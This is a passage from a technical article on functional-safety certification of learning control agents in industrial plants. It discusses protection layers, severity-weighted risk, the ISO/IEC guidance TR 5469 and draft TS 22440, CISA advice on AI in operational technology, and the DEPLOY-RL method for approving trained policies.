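Plants avoid the 340-year test by putting several layers of protection between a fault and an accident. Engineers then multiply the layers' probabilities of failure. An example from the equipment maker ABB estimates the likelihood of a fire after a distillation column ruptures. The estimate is $10^{-9}$ if the sequence starts with a loss of cooling water, but $10^{-8}$ if it starts with a failure of the steam control loop, because a loop that caused the problem can't also count as protection against it. By the same logic, an engineer can't count a learning agent as protection against its own mistakes.

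With independent protection, the accident rate is roughly

$$\text{accidents per hour} \approx \text{demands per hour} \times \text{probability that protection fails on demand}.$$

Suppose the protection fails once in 100 demands and the plant is allowed at most one accident per million hours. The agent can then trigger the protection at most once in 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. Showing this takes 30,000 hours without a trigger, which is about 3.4 years instead of 340. Engineers can test the protection separately by triggering it on purpose, and 300 successes in a row would support the 1-in-100 failure rate.

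An agent that triggers the protection does no damage if the protection works, so a few triggers don't invalidate the test. Four triggers in 100,000 hours, spread over several plants, would still support the claim. But the multiplication is valid only if the protection fails independently of whatever went wrong. If the agent and the automatic shutdown read the same broken temperature sensor, both may fail at once. The deliberate tests also have to resemble the emergencies that the agent creates.

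If the protection system keeps the plant safe, the operator needs to know how often the agent triggers it and what each trigger costs. If the agent saves €50 an hour and a shutdown costs €20,000, it has to run for 400 hours between shutdowns to break even. The safety limit in the example is much stricter, at 10,000 hours. A backup controller that takes over without a shutdown, as in the Darmstadt heating network, costs only the savings lost while it is in control. If takeovers were frequent, the agent would save too little to be useful before it became dangerous.

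Plants can also restrict the agent's commands. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which the agent chooses an economical schedule and a predictive controller below it enforces the constraints. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the system merely reproduces the limiter's behaviour and the agent adds nothing. In a system that responds slowly, fixed limits on commands aren't enough, because a command's safety depends on the current state. In BurnSim, for example, a fuel level of 0.85 is recoverable or fatal depending on the humming.

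A learned control system may need only a small part certified separately. The drone system by Yun and colleagues needs a certified controller only in a small region around a stable state. The learned backup policy that steers the drone there needs no certificate, although the safety proof still depends on an accurate model of the drone.

### Severity

A cost of 0 or 1 records how often a limit is broken, but not how badly. In functional safety, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the two for each kind of event and add the results:

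$$R = \sum_i p_i\, s_i .$$

Suppose policy A overheats a pump 100 times a year, at €1,000 each time, and policy B bursts a vessel once every ten years, at €5 million each time. B causes failures a thousand times less often than A, but its expected loss is €500,000 a year, five times that of A.

Once an agent has crossed the limit, a 0-or-1 cost also gives it no reason to keep the excess small, unless a smaller excess shortens the violation.

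Money is a poor measure of deaths, and official limits become stricter as the possible harm grows. According to British figures cited in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), the highest tolerable risk of death for a worker in a large industrial plant is 1 in 1,000 a year, while a reactor failure that could kill more than 100 people should have a probability below 1 in 10 million a year. Benchmark designers can't set such limits for a plant they don't know, but their benchmark can record the size and duration of each violation so that the plant's engineers can judge its severity.

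### Official guidance

TR 5469 states that established functional safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some forbid it. It gives an example classification based on the AI's role. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety system but can still affect it, for instance by changing how often it has to act. At level D, the AI is so well separated that it has no effect on safety functions.

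A learning agent that can trigger a shutdown fits level C. The classification allows learning during operation only at level D, so that agent has to finish learning before it goes into service. Under this scheme, an agent could explore on a live plant only if other controls kept it from changing the demands on the safety system at all. That condition is stricter than anything the standard benchmarks measure, although TR 5469 presents the scheme as an example, not a rule.

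ISO and IEC are working on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440. Its draft *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* covers both safety functions that use AI and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain worked examples, and was at the committee draft stage when its comment period closed in April 2026.

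Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, give more practical advice to operators of critical infrastructure in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The document recommends testing AI first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It also advises them to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, and to update their safety procedures to cover the new ways AI can fail.

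CISA and its partners mostly give examples of AI that predicts faults or advises operators. An agent that acts every few minutes leaves little time for a human to approve each action, so in practice the human would have to approve limits on its actions instead. The agencies let each operator choose the thresholds.

### DEPLOY-RL

Jang and colleagues propose a way to decide whether a trained policy may go into service. The operator first writes a "deployment contract" that specifies the mix of conditions expected at the plant, the highest acceptable share of failed runs (5% by default) and a conventional fallback controller.

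The program, DEPLOY-RL, then searches a simulator for the conditions at which the policy starts to fail. It predicts the policy's score under untested conditions $x$ and next simulates those with the highest value of

$$a(x) = -\,|\mu(x) - h| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\, w(x).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the predicted score, $h$ is the pass mark, $\sigma(x)$ is the prediction's uncertainty, and $w(x)$ is higher for conditions that are common under the contract. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of the last two terms. The program therefore concentrates on borderline conditions that are likely to occur at the plant. It needed 152 simulated runs, compared with 185 for a similar search without the last term and 280 to 320 for two other methods.

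A neural network turns the results into a predicted risk $\hat{p}$ for the policy. To allow for prediction errors, Jang and colleagues checked the network on 500 other policies that they had already classified as safe or unsafe. A safe policy counts as an error of 0 and an unsafe one as an error of $1-\hat{p}$. The program adds the 451st smallest of these 500 errors to the new policy's predicted risk and approves the policy only if the sum is at most 5%. It therefore can't approve any policy if the network gave 50 or more of the unsafe policies a predicted risk below 95%. The program rejects the new policy if $\hat{p}$ is above 5%. If $\hat{p}$ is at most 5% but the sum is above 5%, the program abstains and the fallback controller runs the plant.

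Jang and colleagues prove that at most 10% of submitted policies will be both unsafe and approved. The share of approved policies that are unsafe can be higher. If the program approved 20 policies out of 100, half of those 20 could be unsafe without exceeding the 10% limit. The proof requires the new policy to come from the same population as the 500 already classified, so an operator who submits only the best of many candidates violates this condition. The 500 classifications must also come from fresh simulated runs, and the network must not change afterwards.

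The measured results were much better. Of the policies the program approved, 4.4% were unsafe, and it reached a yes or no for 88.6% of policies. With the best competing method, 8.6% of approved policies were unsafe, and 79.8% of policies got a yes or no. When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4%. The fallback controller had to take over in 11.4% of episodes, which reduces whatever the agent saves.

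All of this holds only for the simulator. If conditions differ from the contract by 10%, the unsafe share rises to 7.2%. Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant, recalibrating regularly and first running the policy in shadow mode, in which it proposes actions that the plant doesn't carry out.

The default limit is also far above the rates in IEC 61508. A failure in 5% of two-day runs is one every 960 hours, about a thousand times the rate of one per million hours. The limit is closer to a claim about how often the agent will need protection, because a failed run is not necessarily an accident. If every failed run triggered the shutdown system in the earlier example, the operator would have to lower the limit from 5% to about 0.5%. Checking the lower limit for one policy takes about 625 runs without a failure, which is quick in a simulator but would take almost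 three and a half years on the plant.
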